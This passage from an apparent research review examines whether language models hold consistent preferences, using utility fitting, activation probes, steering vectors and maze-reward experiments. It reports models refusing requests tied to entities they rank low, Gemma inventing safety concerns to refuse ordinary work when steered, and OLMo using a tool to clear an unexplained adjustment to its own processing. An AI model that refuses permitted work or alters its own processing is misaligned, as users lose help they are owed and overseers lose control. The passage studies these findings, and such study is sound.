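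Giving GPT-5.5 a clock that reported the time to a millionth of a second, which it could have used to choose randomly, reduced the correlation only to 0.53. The model often decided what the digits meant after seeing them. With a tool that flipped a coin, the correlation fell to 0.14. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 showed no such bias when they reasoned at maximum length. The ratings may also partly reflect what the models thought would be good for the friends. Betley and colleagues collected separate ratings of that, which usually predicted the picks less well but were too similar to the original ratings to rule out this explanation.

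### Do the preferences show up elsewhere?

The museum-fire questions are one attempt to avoid the forced choice. The largest models usually named their highest-utility option in these questions too, so the ranking does not depend on the letters A and B. But a free-form answer to a hypothetical question is still a statement about what the model would choose, so agreement between the two formats is only weak evidence of what the model does in other work.

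Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), at the UK government's AI Security Institute, looked at that other work in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* They first confirmed with two methods that five leading models had highly consistent preferences. When the models then advised simulated users about donations, all five gave advice that matched their own preferences, without being instructed to act on them. All five also refused more often when a request involved an entity they ranked lower.

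The refusals are ambiguous evidence. If post-training taught a model to avoid a subject, that training could produce both the low utility and the refusals, without one causing the other. The donation advice is harder to explain this way, because the model was free to recommend any of the causes.

Preferences had much less effect on how well the models performed. On BoolQ, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions, two models were more accurate, by less than one percentage point, when the task involved an entity they preferred. One model showed the opposite pattern, and two showed no significant relationship. Slama and colleagues found no evidence that preferences affected performance on complex tasks in which the models worked as agents.

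This agrees with the writing competition that Zhou and Ackerman ran, in which the promise of a preferred outcome had no reliable effect on the models' work in any of the 28 combinations of model and writing task. Wider gaps in utility did not help. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives produced no better work than a competition with no stated prize. Letting the models reason before writing did not change the result for essays.

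But some stated consequences did affect the models' work. When winning would fund something harmful, judges preferred the resulting work over work from a competition with no sponsor only 40.5% of the time. Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that post-training had probably taught the models to avoid, so the weaker work may be a mild form of refusal. A model's own ranking of outcomes did not predict when a consequence would affect its work.

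An exploratory experiment by Betley and colleagues seems to point the other way. They told models to send a small amount of bitcoin to a named recipient, using a tool that always failed, and counted the attempts before the model gave up. The models made more attempts for recipients they had rated highly, with correlations of 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These figures are imprecise because there were only about 15 recipients per model.

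The findings are consistent with each other if preferences mainly affect decisions. Recommending a charity, refusing a request, picking an activity and retrying a payment are all choices between alternatives. Writing a better paragraph is not, and post-training generally rewards good work whatever the subject. However, nobody designed these experiments to test this distinction, and they used different models and options.

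Strategic games are a harder test, because several motives compete in each decision. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) used 15 established tests from behavioural economics to measure the weight models gave to their own payoff, other players' payoffs, inequality and the environment. The models then played three games in which these goals conflict. The preferences measured in the tests did not consistently predict how the models played.

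However, a model of behaviour fitted to one game did help to predict choices in the others. Abels and colleagues take this as a sign that the games reveal preferences that the standard tests miss. Some of this success may come from habits that their fitted models also include, such as repeating the previous move or planning only one round ahead. If Abels and colleagues are right, a few numbers can describe a language model's motives across several situations, but asking it direct questions may be a poor way to find them.

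### What the method does not guarantee

The strongest reply to the sceptic is that the measurements could have failed. Fitting a utility model always produces a scale, but the scale doesn't always predict new choices. If a language model chose at random, the scale would be right about half the time. Zhou and Ackerman's fitted utilities were right 94.4% of the time.

Some of that accuracy was easy to achieve. Three of their four sets of outcomes described numbers of people or animals saved, such as 60 giant pandas, and a model that preferred larger numbers would be fairly predictable. The fourth set consisted of policy proposals without such counts, but the utilities still predicted 92.1% of its held-out choices.

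A model is also unlikely to avoid cycles by chance when there are many options. If it tossed a coin for every pair, it would avoid cycles only 12% of the time with five options, and about one time in ten million with ten. For n options, the probability is n!/2^(n(n−1)/2), which is the number of possible rankings divided by the number of possible sets of choices. A low rate of cycles among 500 outcomes therefore reflects a property of the model.

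The same prompts, outcomes and fitting method also gave less coherent results for less capable models. If the method created the coherence, it should have done so for every model. Some of the trend with size could arise because weaker models are worse at answering questionnaires. A model that often picks a letter regardless of the options will look incoherent whatever its preferences are. But this doesn't explain why the capable models' answers are coherent.

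The sceptic's argument is strongest against the inference that a model computes a single number because a single number predicts its choices. Consistent choices guarantee that such a prediction is possible, but they aren't evidence that the model computes the number. A probe doesn't settle the question, since it can find a direction for a weighted sum that the network never computes, and several different probes may predict the choices equally well. Anyone who believes in a single internal scale has to show that the network uses it, for instance by steering along the direction and checking whether choices about unrelated things change together. They also have to explain why an irrelevant third option can change the odds so much, and why outcomes that a model ranks highly don't improve its work.

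Sceptics who think the forced choice created the ranking have to explain why that ranking also predicts donation advice and picks that were meant to be random. The claim that any consistent chooser would look simple assumes consistency without explaining why training to predict text and please raters should produce it, or why people would recognise so many of the resulting preferences.

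## Does the direction track what the model values, or only what a task is about?

Gemma-3-27B's default Assistant strongly prefers mathematics and fiction to most other work, and it avoids harmful requests. A probe could therefore predict many of its choices by detecting the kind of task, such as a mathematics problem or a harmful request, without detecting a preference.

*Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, an earlier report from the project that led to Gilg and colleagues' paper, describes this confound and a way to test for it. If the model's preferences change while the wording of the task stays the same, the direction's reading should change too if it represents an evaluation, but not if it represents only a description of the task.

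### Building the probe

Gilg and colleagues applied the same procedure to Gemma-3-27B and a larger open model, Qwen-3.5-122B. Their 6,000 tasks make about 18 million pairs, far too many to compare, so they chose pairs with an algorithm from Mazeika and colleagues that favours pairs with close utility estimates and tasks with few comparisons so far. The earlier report used the same approach on 10,000 tasks, with about 15 comparisons per task. Three repeat runs gave utilities that correlated with the original ones at 0.94.

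The researchers collected activations by showing the model each task alone, as an ordinary request. The model had no other task to compare it with and no "A" or "B" to answer, so the probe can't be detecting an upcoming choice. They recorded the residual stream at the token that closes the user's message in Gemma, and at the last token before the reply in Qwen, where probes did slightly better.

The probe is a *ridge regression*, which chooses the weights w and the constant b to minimise

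Σ (uᵢ − w·xᵢ − b)² + α|w|²

Here uᵢ is the fitted utility of task i, xᵢ is its activation, and α sets the penalty on large weights. The researchers fitted the weights on 4,000 tasks, chose α using 1,000 validation tasks, and tested the probe on the last 1,000. The exact penalty mattered little, since the correlation on the validation tasks stayed between 0.862 and 0.870 as α rose from 1,000 to about 21,500.

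The utilities of the test tasks came from a separate run of comparisons. If all 6,000 tasks had shared one fit, an error in a training task's utility could have spread to the test tasks compared with it, and predicting that error could have raised the probe's score.

On the test tasks, the correlation was 0.943 in Qwen and 0.867 in Gemma. Both are high, but a probe on Gemma's second layer already reaches about 0.6. The network has done little processing by then, so fairly shallow features of the text must predict a good part of the ranking.

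### New topics and a separate text encoder

A probe that had learned only how much the model likes each topic could not predict utilities for tasks in a new topic. Gilg and colleagues therefore sorted the tasks into 14 topics, trained the probe on 13 of them and predicted utilities in the one left out, repeating this for every topic. The correlation between predicted and actual utilities was 0.834 in Gemma and 0.872 in Qwen. Leaving topics out reduced the variation explained from 75% to 70% in Gemma and from 89% to 76% in Qwen, so Qwen's probe had relied more on topic.

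Different topics still share features. A coding request and a short story can both be long, repetitive or slightly dubious, and a probe that detected these qualities would work on topics absent from its training data.

To test how well a task's content alone predicts the same utilities, the researchers trained another linear probe on the output of a text encoder, a model that turns a text into a vector summarizing its meaning. The encoder makes no choices between tasks, so this probe serves a purpose similar to that of Hewitt and Liang's control tasks. The probes on Gemma and Qwen predicted the utilities better than the encoder probe did, and by a wider margin on held-out topics.

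The baseline result depends heavily on the strength of the encoder. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* used an encoder with only 22 million parameters, which reached a correlation of 0.35 on held-out topics, compared with 0.82 for Gemma. A reader objected that this baseline was unfair and suggested Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which has about 8 billion parameters. With that encoder, the baseline came close to a probe on the pretrained version of Gemma, so much of the original gap was due to the weak encoder. The later paper uses the stronger encoder, but Gemma is more than three times its size and may outperform it simply by describing tasks better.

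### The same task under different preferences

The more informative tests keep the task the same and change what the model prefers. One set of prompts told the model that it liked or disliked one of eight subjects, including cats, gardening and rainy weather. An example is "You adore cheese". The probe's training had not targeted any of these subjects. For each task, the researchers compared the change in the model's chance of choosing the task with the change in the probe's score. For example, if "You adore cheese" raises the chance of choosing a task about Camembert from 0.5 to 0.9, the change in behaviour is 0.4.

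Across the tasks that a prompt targeted, the two changes correlated at about 0.95. What the task is about can't explain this, since the task was the same with and without the prompt. This figure somewhat overstates the probe's accuracy. Half the prompts push choices up and half push them down, so a probe that got only the sign of the change right would still produce a high correlation. In the earlier report, the correlation was 0.65 over all tasks, most of which had nothing to do with the prompt.

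That report also measured a full new set of utilities under each prompt. These barely correlated with the default Assistant's utilities (0.11), but the probe, with its original weights, still predicted them at 0.63.

Gilg and colleagues used mathematics problems about cheese to make it harder to argue that the probe responds to overlap between prompt and task, such as the word "cheese" appearing in both. In one prompt they told the model that it loves cheese and finds mathematics tedious, and in a second they told it the reverse. Both prompts mention the same two subjects in nearly the same words, so counting overlaps would give them similar scores. They differ in which subject the model is said to like. Neither prompt includes instructions for weighing a liked subject against a disliked kind of work, so the model has to decide. Over 48 such conditions, changes in the probe's score correlated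 with changes in the model's choices at 0.88. When the prompt mentioned only one of the two subjects, the correlation was 0.86.

The most fine-grained version of the test used a ten-sentence biography in which only one sentence varied. The character was fascinated by TED talks on AI in one variant and found them painfully dull in another. The researchers then ranked 50 tasks by how much the probe's score differed between the two variants. On Gemma, the task that matched the changed sentence ranked first in 36 of 40 comparisons, compared with about one expected by chance. The earlier report's version of this test had the same result, and in all four misses the matching task ranked second to a similar one. On Qwen, the matching task ranked first in 26 of 28 comparisons, and both misses involved the same mathematics problem.

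Picking out the right task is easier than predicting the size of the change. Across all tasks and comparisons in this test, changes in score correlated with changes in choice at only 0.62 in Gemma and 0.63 in Qwen.

### A persona that prefers harm

Prompts about cheese leave most of the Assistant's values unchanged. Gilg and colleagues also used a persona called Damien Kross, who enjoys cruelty for its own sake and is disgusted by constructive work. He was the only one of the 15 personas in their initial survey whose utilities correlated negatively with the default Assistant's.

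They paired each of about 500 harmful requests with a harmless rewrite, keeping a pair when at least two of three language-model judges agreed on the labels. Human review of 30 prompts matched 29 of the labels. They filled in the assistant's turn beforehand, read the probe at the end of that turn, and subtracted the average score for harmless items from the average for harmful ones.

Harmful items scored far lower under the default Assistant (a difference of −4.52), but the same items scored higher under the evil persona (+1.15). Only the persona prompt had changed. If the direction represented harmfulness, the difference would have kept its sign.

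The text encoder also received the persona prompt, and its difference shrank by about two thirds, from −3.23 to −1.01, but stayed negative. The researchers accept that the encoder carries some evaluation, because its probe was trained to predict utilities and because evaluative features may be useful for modelling language. The encoder also separated harmful from harmless requests better than the preference vector did at the end of the user's message. A smaller gap under the evil persona is therefore weak evidence of evaluation, since the encoder shows one too and has no tasks to choose between. Gemma differs from the encoder because its gap changed sign.

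The gap between harmful and harmless items reversed in only one of the four settings tested. At the end of the user's message in both models, and at the end of the assistant's turn in Qwen, the evil persona only narrowed the gap. Some of this narrowing might come from the probe losing accuracy in an unfamiliar persona. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* reports that models encode the same trait, such as assertiveness, differently in different personas, and that probes fitted on the standard assistant may be less accurate on other personas. Lost accuracy should shrink the gap towards zero but not reverse it, so it could explain the three partial results more easily than the reversal.

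### Steering the choice

A direction can track preferences closely without influencing choices. To test whether it influences them, Gilg and colleagues gave Gemma two tasks in one prompt, added the direction to the activations at one task's tokens and subtracted it at the other's. They intervened at layer 23, using a probe fitted at that layer.

The strongest steering added or subtracted a vector 6% as long as a typical activation. This is small compared with the whole activation but large along a single direction. An activation of length 100 in 5,376 dimensions usually extends only about 1.4 along a random direction, and the steering shifts it by 6.

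Across 150 pairs of tasks, the chance that Gemma chose the steered task rose from about 0.01 at the most negative steering strength to 0.99 at the most positive. Random directions of the same length had no effect. The vector's effect was similar for pairs of harmless tasks, pairs of harmful tasks and pairs with one of each. Steering along the vector also changed how often Gemma refused requests.

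When the researchers steered only one of the two tasks, the total swing was about half as large. For pairs of harmless tasks, nearly all of the swing came from subtracting the direction, which made the model choose the steered task less often. Adding the direction had little effect. Under the evil persona, adding it did make the model choose harmless tasks more often. One explanation is that the default Assistant already finds most harmless tasks acceptable, whereas the evil persona starts out disliking them.

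These effects are much larger than those in *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, where steering changed the probability of a choice by only about 17 percentage points and the report called the causal evidence weak. The earlier experiment steered at layer 31 instead of 23, used a vector 3% as long as a typical activation instead of 6%, and tested 300 pairs on which the model's choices were divided. Divided choices should be easier to change, so the new pairs probably don't explain the larger effects. But the old selection also allowed pairs where Gemma always chose whichever task came first, and those may have been harder to steer.

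The layer seems to have mattered most to whether steering worked. In a sweep across the network at a fixed strength, steering began to work well at layer 17, peaked at 23, weakened after 26 and had little effect above 35. The probe predicts utilities best between layers 26 and 35, where steering was already weakening.

A further experiment suggests why. Gilg and colleagues ran the same pair of tasks in both orders and copied the activation at the token closing the user's message from one run into the other. Copying it at any layer from 28 to 34 reversed the model's stated choice more than half the time, while copying it at layer 24 or 35 almost never did. They tentatively suggest that Gemma evaluates the tasks at their own tokens in the earlier layers, then gathers the result at the closing token and reads the answer from there. On this account, much of the transfer would already have happened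 by layer 31, where the first experiment steered, so editing the tasks' tokens there would come too late.

The figures of 0.01 and 0.99 are exploratory. The team extended the range from 5% to 6% after seeing the results for the 150 pairs, and 38 of those pairs contained a task they had used to choose the layer. These decisions are unlikely to explain an effect that runs from 0.01 to 0.99, especially since random directions had no effect.

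Steering shows that the direction can control Gemma's choices, but not that Gemma needs it. When the researchers removed the direction entirely from the activations, 98–99% of choices stayed the same, so other parts of the network must carry enough information to reach the same choices without it. The researchers do not claim that their probe found the only such direction.

### Steering in other models

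Steering had almost no effect on Qwen-3.5-122B. At layer 38, where the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.946 with the model's utilities, steering changed the chance of a choice by 0.06, compared with 0.94 in Gemma. Steering up to 40 times as hard didn't strengthen the effect. Qwen is a *mixture-of-experts* model, which sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks, and Gilg and colleagues cite work in which adding a single direction has weaker effects on such models.

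The steering test on Qwen was also small, with ten pairs of tasks at six layers. The two shallowest layers tested were a quarter of the way and halfway through the network. In Gemma, steering works best at layers 17 to 26 of 62, about 27% to 42% of the way through, so the Qwen test skipped that range. The Qwen results so far are good evidence that the direction tracks preferences, but not that it influences them.

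In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) tested more models with a vector they built without measuring any preferences. They had a language model write short first-person passages expressing contentment, relief, dread, frustration and other states. The vector was the difference between the average activations for positive and negative passages, with the main patterns that also appear in neutral text removed.

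The model being tested then "visited" two zones with meaningless labels, such as Zone K7 and Zone M2, six times each, and wrote a few sentences about every visit. In the cleanest version of the experiment, the model wrote these passages without steering. Berg and Kaiser added the vector only while the model reread the passages about one zone, then turned it off and asked which zone the model would like to continue in. The text was identical in every condition, so any difference in the model's choice had to come from the *KV cache*, the stored results of processing earlier tokens that a model uses to produce later ones.

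In five of seven open models, positive steering made the model favour the steered zone and negative steering made it avoid that zone, in proportion to the steering strength. In those five, steering with directions for indoor versus outdoor, large versus small, and fast versus slow had smaller effects. These directions are a stricter control than random ones, which may fail to change choices only because they don't correspond to any concept in the model.

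Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-32B were the exceptions. Gemma tended to shift away from the steered zone whichever way the vector pointed. When the researchers also asked which zone the models would avoid, and combined the answers to both questions, the valence vector outperformed all 24 random directions in all seven models, though Gemma's effect shrank at the largest doses. They steered every model at its middle layer. In Gemma this is layer 31, where steering gave a modest 17-point shift in the earlier experiment, so they may have missed the layers where Gemma is most responsive.

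### Preference or compliance with the prompt

The tests that change the model's preferences mostly do so through the prompt. When the prompt includes "You adore cheese", a cheese task is both what the character would like and what the prompt seems to call for. The same is true of harmful tasks under the evil persona. The vector might therefore track how well a task fits the prompt.

Under the evil persona, the effect of steering depends on which task's tokens the researchers modify, and steering can make the model choose harmless work. If the direction simply made the model more obedient to its persona, steering would favour the harmful task whichever task was steered. Moving the persona prompt to an earlier message left the steering effect nearly intact, with a range of 0.10 to 0.90 instead of 0.06 to 0.94. Gemma also refused ordinary requests at both extremes of steering, inventing safety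 concerns at one and dismissing the work as beneath it at the other, so the effect isn't compliance with the user either.

Gilg and colleagues trained the probe on the default Assistant, with no persona prompt. The Assistant preferred mathematics to other harmless work without being instructed to, and the probe predicts how it ranks such tasks. A similar probe on Llama-3.1-8B also predicted some of the preferences of versions that got their character from fine-tuning rather than a persona prompt.

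A subtler version is still possible, in which a model attaches a mark to each task that means "this is the right thing for me to do here". Adding the direction to a task's tokens would then strengthen that task's mark, and the effect would follow the steered task, just as it would if the mark meant "I would like this". Gilg and colleagues say their evidence does not rule out every explanation based on following instructions or on how prominent a task is in its context.

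Work on the same Gemma model gives this version some support. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) fitted a direction that separated correct from incorrect answers to yes-or-no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. They then told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it a couple of reversed answers. After that, incorrect answers scored higher along the "factuality" direction than correct ones. A direction for ethics reversed in the same way. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that such directions may track which behaviour the model represents as correct, which usually coincides with the truth because post-training rewards truthful answers.

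The preference vector behaves similarly. In Gemma, it gives true statements higher scores than false ones, with a gap of 1.9 standard deviations at the end of the user's message. When the prompt described a compulsive liar, the gap reversed to −1.84. Gilg and colleagues report reversals in Gemma for their lying prompts generally, and one of these prompts only told the model to state the opposite of every fact. A compulsive liar might be said to like falsehoods, but this instruction described no character or tastes. It made false statements the correct response without giving the model a reason to like them.

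The problems about cheese are the best evidence that the direction tracks what the model values. The prompt gives two competing considerations and no rule for combining them, yet the direction still follows the model's choice. If the direction tracks correctness, it must track the model's own judgement of what is right for its current role, which is already close to an evaluation.

An adapted version of opposite day could more cleanly separate the model's preferences from what an instruction calls for. Researchers could tell the model to choose whichever task it would like less, then measure the vector's score for each task. The model's choices should reverse. If the scores stayed the same, the vector would be tracking the model's preference, and if they reversed too, it would be tracking what the instruction calls for.

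## Is the representation there before post-training?

Gilg and colleagues found their preference vector in a model that had already been post-trained, so it could have formed at any stage of training. The first two views differ on what the base model, the network before post-training, should contain. If models learn a scale of good and bad from human writing, the base model should already have one. If post-training creates the scale, the base model should have at most some of what the scale is built from.

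Most of the evidence comes from comparing activations before and after post-training. Liu and colleagues found that base models tend to pick the first option whatever the question, so asking them directly doesn't settle the matter.

### Pleasantness in text embeddings

An early clue came from OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, a model that doesn't write replies and only turns texts into vectors so that software can compare their meanings. *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in Language Model Embeddings* (Freire, Tan and colleagues, 2024) tested these vectors on the utilitarian part of the ETHICS dataset, for which people had ranked experiences by how pleasant a typical American would find them. In one pair of experiences, someone eats either an apple or a laundry detergent pod because it looks tasty, and finds it sour.

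Freire and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. They used the rankings only afterwards, to learn which end of the direction was the pleasant one and where to put the threshold. This one direction identified the more pleasant experience in 73.9% of test pairs, where guessing would get 50%. BERT-large, an older language model, reached 74.6% after fine-tuning on the full set of training examples.

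That result was unusually good. Across the four model families Freire and colleagues tested, a single component averaged between 53% and 63% accuracy, depending on the family and the method of comparison. Using 300 components raised the best score to 81.8%, so much of the information about pleasantness lay outside the first one. The method also benefited from the choice of dataset, as they acknowledge. The utilitarian part of ETHICS concentrates on pleasure and pain, so the direction of greatest variation was likely to be related to pleasantness.

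A network can encode how pleasant an event would be for a person without being trained as an assistant, but there is only weak evidence that it does so along a single direction. Representing what people enjoy is also quite different from ranking tasks as an assistant does.

### Predicting the Assistant's choices from the base model

*Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* made a more direct comparison by training a probe on pretrained Gemma's activations to predict the utilities derived from post-trained Gemma's choices. Pretrained Gemma had read the same tasks but never chosen between them. On topics absent from the probe's training, the predictions correlated with the utilities at 0.63, which corresponds to about 40% of the variation in the utilities. The correlation was 0.82 (67%) using post-trained Gemma's own activations and 0.35 (12%) using the small text encoder.

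The gap between the two versions of Gemma was widest for harmful requests, security and legal questions, sensitive creative writing, mathematics and coding, all areas that post-training concentrates on. Mathematics is one of the Assistant's favourite topics and harmful requests are what it avoids most, so post-training seems to have strongly influenced what falls at the ends of the scale.

Part of the gap may come from probing the two models at different tokens. The probe on the post-trained model read the token that opens the assistant's turn, where that model plausibly gathers the information it needs for its reply. The probe on the base model read the last token of the task, which might be a full stop. The figure of 0.63 could therefore understate what the base model represents.

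The report offers two readings of that figure. The first is that pre-training teaches a model to represent the values of whatever character it is playing, and post-training then uses this general mechanism for the Assistant. This is close to the persona selection model. The base model's representation would then be truly evaluative, but it would belong to the character and not to the network. The slides for the talk *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience* similarly attribute evaluative representations in language models more to persona modelling than to reinforcement learning.

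On the second reading, the base model has only descriptive features that happen to correlate with the Assistant's preferences. The report compares them to an animal's representation that an action leads to food. That representation would predict what a hungry animal does, but it describes the action without rating it as good or bad. Post-training might later turn such features into an evaluation.

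The stronger text encoder makes the second, purely descriptive reading harder to dismiss, because it did nearly as well as pretrained Gemma and plays no character. Tests that keep the task fixed and change the character, such as "You adore cheese", could separate the readings. The report ran these tests on the post-trained model. If the pretrained model's probe also followed such changes, that would be hard to explain with the descriptive reading alone.

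### Good and bad replies

Galatolo and Beloucif (2026), in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, trained linear probes on pretrained and post-trained versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen models to identify which of two replies raters had chosen. The probes did about equally well before and after post-training. Accuracy depended much more on the dataset, peaking above 75% on Nectar and levelling off at around 60% on HH-RLHF, whose human raters agree with each other only about 63% of the time.

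A model might do well on this test because its pre-training text included the Nectar preference data. Meta released Llama 2 four months before Nectar appeared, so repeating the test with that model checks for this. The probe reached 78.3%.

Post-training moved the average activations for chosen and rejected replies up to 40% further apart on the standard datasets. On PRISM, which records the preferences of people from many countries, the separation shrank or disappeared. A base model seems to hold information about many people's standards for a good reply, and post-training strengthens the standards that developers train on at the expense of others. This fits the view that models learn these standards from human writing, and it suggests that post-training selects among them.

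### A maze with no good or bad words

A weakness of probing here is that the researcher decides in advance what to look for. Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026), in *How's it going*, instead gave language models a new goal with as little meaning as possible, trained them to pursue it, and then examined which internal direction the training had used.

The model moved through a maze. At each step it went in one of four directions, onto a tile marked with an emoji of a triangular ruler, a card index or a receipt. Reinforcement learning rewarded the model for landing on the ruler, punished it for landing on the card index, and did neither for the receipt. The researchers chose these emoji because none seemed more cheerful than the others. They call the rewarded tile Gold, the punished tile Mold and the neutral tile Path.

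After training, they averaged the model's activations over choices that led to each kind of tile. In a discussion below Han's summary of *How's it going*, Han gives the formula for the reward vector:

v_Gold = a_Gold − (a_Mold + a_Path)/2

Here a_Gold is the average activation for choices that led to Gold, and likewise for the other two. The punishment vector, v_Mold, is defined the same way but with Gold and Mold swapped.

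The two vectors pointed in nearly opposite directions. This would be trivial if the maze had only two kinds of tile, since a_Gold − a_Mold is the reverse of a_Mold − a_Gold. The neutral tile makes the result more informative, but even if the three averages were equally far apart, the formula would still give a cosine of −0.5. A stricter version measures both vectors from the neutral tile, as a_Gold − a_Path and a_Mold − a_Path. Equally spaced averages would then give a cosine of +0.5, but Han reports that the vectors remained opposed. The trained models therefore placed the neutral tile roughly between the good one and the bad one, as on a scale.

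#### Effects outside the maze

The vectors came from a game about stationery, but they had broad effects. Passing the punishment vector through the model's output layer raised the scores of tokens related to failure and impossibility. Steering with it made models report that things were going badly, express more uncertainty, refuse more requests and repeatedly abandon a line of reasoning to start again. The reward vector had the opposite effects.

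The researchers also compared the vectors with the model's representations of emotions. After maze training, the vectors separated pleasant emotions from unpleasant ones. Vectors extracted the same way before training barely did, as one would expect if rulers and card indexes meant nothing to the model at that point.

On mathematics problems and questions from MMLU, activations extended further along the reward vector when the model's answer was right, and further along the punishment vector when it was wrong. This held even among answers the model gave with similar confidence. Han and colleagues conclude that the two vectors form an axis of "functional welfare". They use the term to mean an estimate of how well things are going for the system relative to its goals, and do not claim that the model feels anything.

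#### Older than the maze

The maze training seems to have attached the tiles to an axis that the model already had, rather than creating a new one. The researchers took the vectors from a maze-trained model and added them to a copy without that training. Steering had the same kinds of effect on sentiment, confidence, backtracking and refusal, and the axis still tracked whether answers were correct. It did not track the tiles, which this copy had not been trained to treat as good or bad.

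Qwen3-4B-Instruct, one of the models in the study, had been through plenty of post-training before any training on the maze, and its axis could have come from that earlier post-training. But the effects also appear in models that have only been pre-trained. On this basis, Han and colleagues argue that the axis is "recruited, rather than created, by post-training".

Swapping the rewarded and punished emoji did not change the results, which rules out the explanation that models simply like the ruler emoji. *Desiderata for functional welfare experiments on LLMs* still calls the maze only "(mostly)" neutral. The results also held across model sizes, model families and reinforcement learning algorithms, and whether training adjusted all the parameters or only a low-rank adapter. They largely persisted when supervised fine-tuning replaced reinforcement learning, so a numerical reward is not essential.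 It may be enough that training teaches the model which outcomes to seek.

This is hard to explain under the strongest form of the post-training view. The training used a direction that was already associated with failure, doubt and unpleasant emotions, even though the maze's reward had no connection to human tastes and a network could have learned it along a new, meaningless direction. The third view predicts this, since connecting a tile to an existing scale takes a smaller change than building a new one. The human-writing view explains why such a scale was available.

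An independent replication by davidafrica, published in *functional-wellbeing*, gives partial support. It reports a cosine of −0.86 between the two vectors in the later layers of Qwen3-14B, about the same as the −0.85 it cites from the original study. The cosine was +0.15 early in that model's training, so the opposition developed as the model learned. For Qwen3-4B it was −0.54, only slightly more negative than the −0.5 that three equally spaced averages would produce. For Llama-3.1-8B it was +0.09, but that model never mastered the maze, so it may not have learned that the tiles were good or bad.

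Maze training also did not clearly make the models like the Gold emoji, a ruler, in other contexts. Han tested this with some questions and describes the result as unclear and probably null. The new preference apparently applied only in the maze, although the axis affected behaviour well outside it.

### A direction that barely moves while choices change

The maze study tests whether a scale exists before post-training. Berg and Kaiser used their two-zone experiment to investigate when a model begins using this scale to make choices. In that experiment, they steer the model during its visits to one zone and stop steering before it chooses.

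Steering can affect the choice by two routes. In the original version of the experiment, the researchers steered the model while it wrote its descriptions, so the steering changed the text. Under negative steering, the finished OLMo-2-32B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, called one zone "downright terrifying". A model could avoid that zone simply because it read its own description. Berg and Kaiser call this the text channel. To measure it, they had the model reread the transcript from the beginning without steering, then choose. They attribute any further effect of keeping the original stored activations, with the text unchanged, to a hidden-state channel.

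The researchers measured choice by the *margin*, the log-probability of the steered zone's name minus that of the other zone's. In one session where the text was written without steering, the margin was 1.78 when the model processed the text normally and 3.53 when they steered it during the passages about one zone. The odds for that zone rose from about 6 to 1 to about 34 to 1, although the text was identical.

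The Allen Institute has released checkpoints of OLMo-2-32B from each stage of training, so Berg and Kaiser could repeat the measurement on the base model and after supervised fine-tuning, DPO, and a final round of reinforcement learning. They gave all four versions the same transcripts, which the final model had generated under steering, and ran 80 sessions for each.

The valence vector built from the base model had a cosine of 0.995 with the one built from the final model, an angle of under six degrees. The base model therefore distinguishes passages about contentment from passages about dread in almost exactly the way the final model does. But both channels had little effect on the base model's choices. Their effect grew after supervised fine-tuning, came close to its final strength after DPO, and weakened slightly in the last round of reinforcement learning. Using each version's own vector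 instead of the final model's made no real difference to these results.

Supervised fine-tuning rotated the valence vector by about five degrees and DPO rotated it by only one, yet most of the vector's influence on choice appeared during DPO. Berg and Kaiser suggest that preference optimisation teaches the model to associate positive internal states with the replies that raters prefer, using a representation of valence that it already has.

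Fine-tuning usually changes a network's activations only slightly, so the cosines for many other concepts would probably be just as high. A stable vector also shows only that the base model can tell pleasant passages from unpleasant ones, not that it evaluates its own options.

### Having a scale and choosing by it

These results suggest that "Does the base model have preferences?" combines two questions: whether the model represents how good something is, and whether that representation determines what it picks. The first can be true without the second. Similarly, an assistant who sorts a critic's film reviews into "good" and "bad" may still choose films by what is showing nearby.

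The scale influences what a base model writes. The sentiment unit that Radford and colleagues found in 2017 controlled whether a network wrote favourable or unfavourable reviews, and the axis from the maze study changes the tone and confidence of text from models with no post-training. Base OLMo can represent a zone as pleasant, but it mostly doesn't choose zones on that basis.

One objection is that base OLMo may not have understood the question. The experiment was written as a conversation between a user and an assistant, a format base models have had little practice with. When a narrator calls one place terrifying and the other delightful, a base model that has read millions of stories should be able to predict that the narrator will go to the delightful one. Base OLMo barely did so in the text channel, which suggests that it had trouble with the format. Putting the same choice inside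 a short story would be a fairer test, and the base model might do much better on it.

The units of measurement could also inflate the apparent jump at DPO. The margin is a difference in log-probabilities, so any training that makes a model more decisive will enlarge it. If DPO doubled every difference between OLMo's answers, the effect of valence would double too, without any new connection between valence and choice. However, this is a less natural explanation for an effect that starts near zero.

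Work on truth and authorship shows that models often represent something without using it in their answers. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared linear probes with models' answers in six base models and their post-trained versions. For true and false statements that included negations, probes recovered the truth almost perfectly from every model. Several base models made no use of it when they answered, but post-training fixed their answers.

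Post-training did not help with every kind of question, so it does more than teach models how to answer. When the task was to judge whether a person or an AI had written a German text, probes again did well, but the models' answers were poor and post-training on average made them worse. Laubrock also added 2,000 correctly labelled judgements about news articles to a model's fine-tuning data. The model's answers improved on newspaper and textbook passages but became systematically wrong on chat messages. Probe results on the texts themselves changed little. So a modest amount of training can determine how, and even in which direction, a model uses what it represents. Preference data might have the same effect on how a model uses a scale of good and bad, though Laubrock did not study preferences.

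A probe can also outperform a model's own judgments after post-training. Galatolo and Beloucif asked small post-trained assistants to judge which of two replies was better. Qwen3-0.6B scored 50% on all three datasets, no better than guessing, while a probe on its activations scored between 58% and 75%.

In the final OLMo model, the connection between valence and action extends beyond the two zones. Berg and Kaiser gave the model a tool that would clear an unexplained "adjustment" to its processing. It used the tool on about 35% of turns when the adjustment was strong negative steering, 7% when it was a random direction, and 4–5% when it was positive steering. The model did not seek out positive steering. It switched it on in 13.5% of conversations, compared with 10% when it had not been steered beforehand. The researchers ran this test only on the final model, so it doesn't show when the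 behaviour arose.

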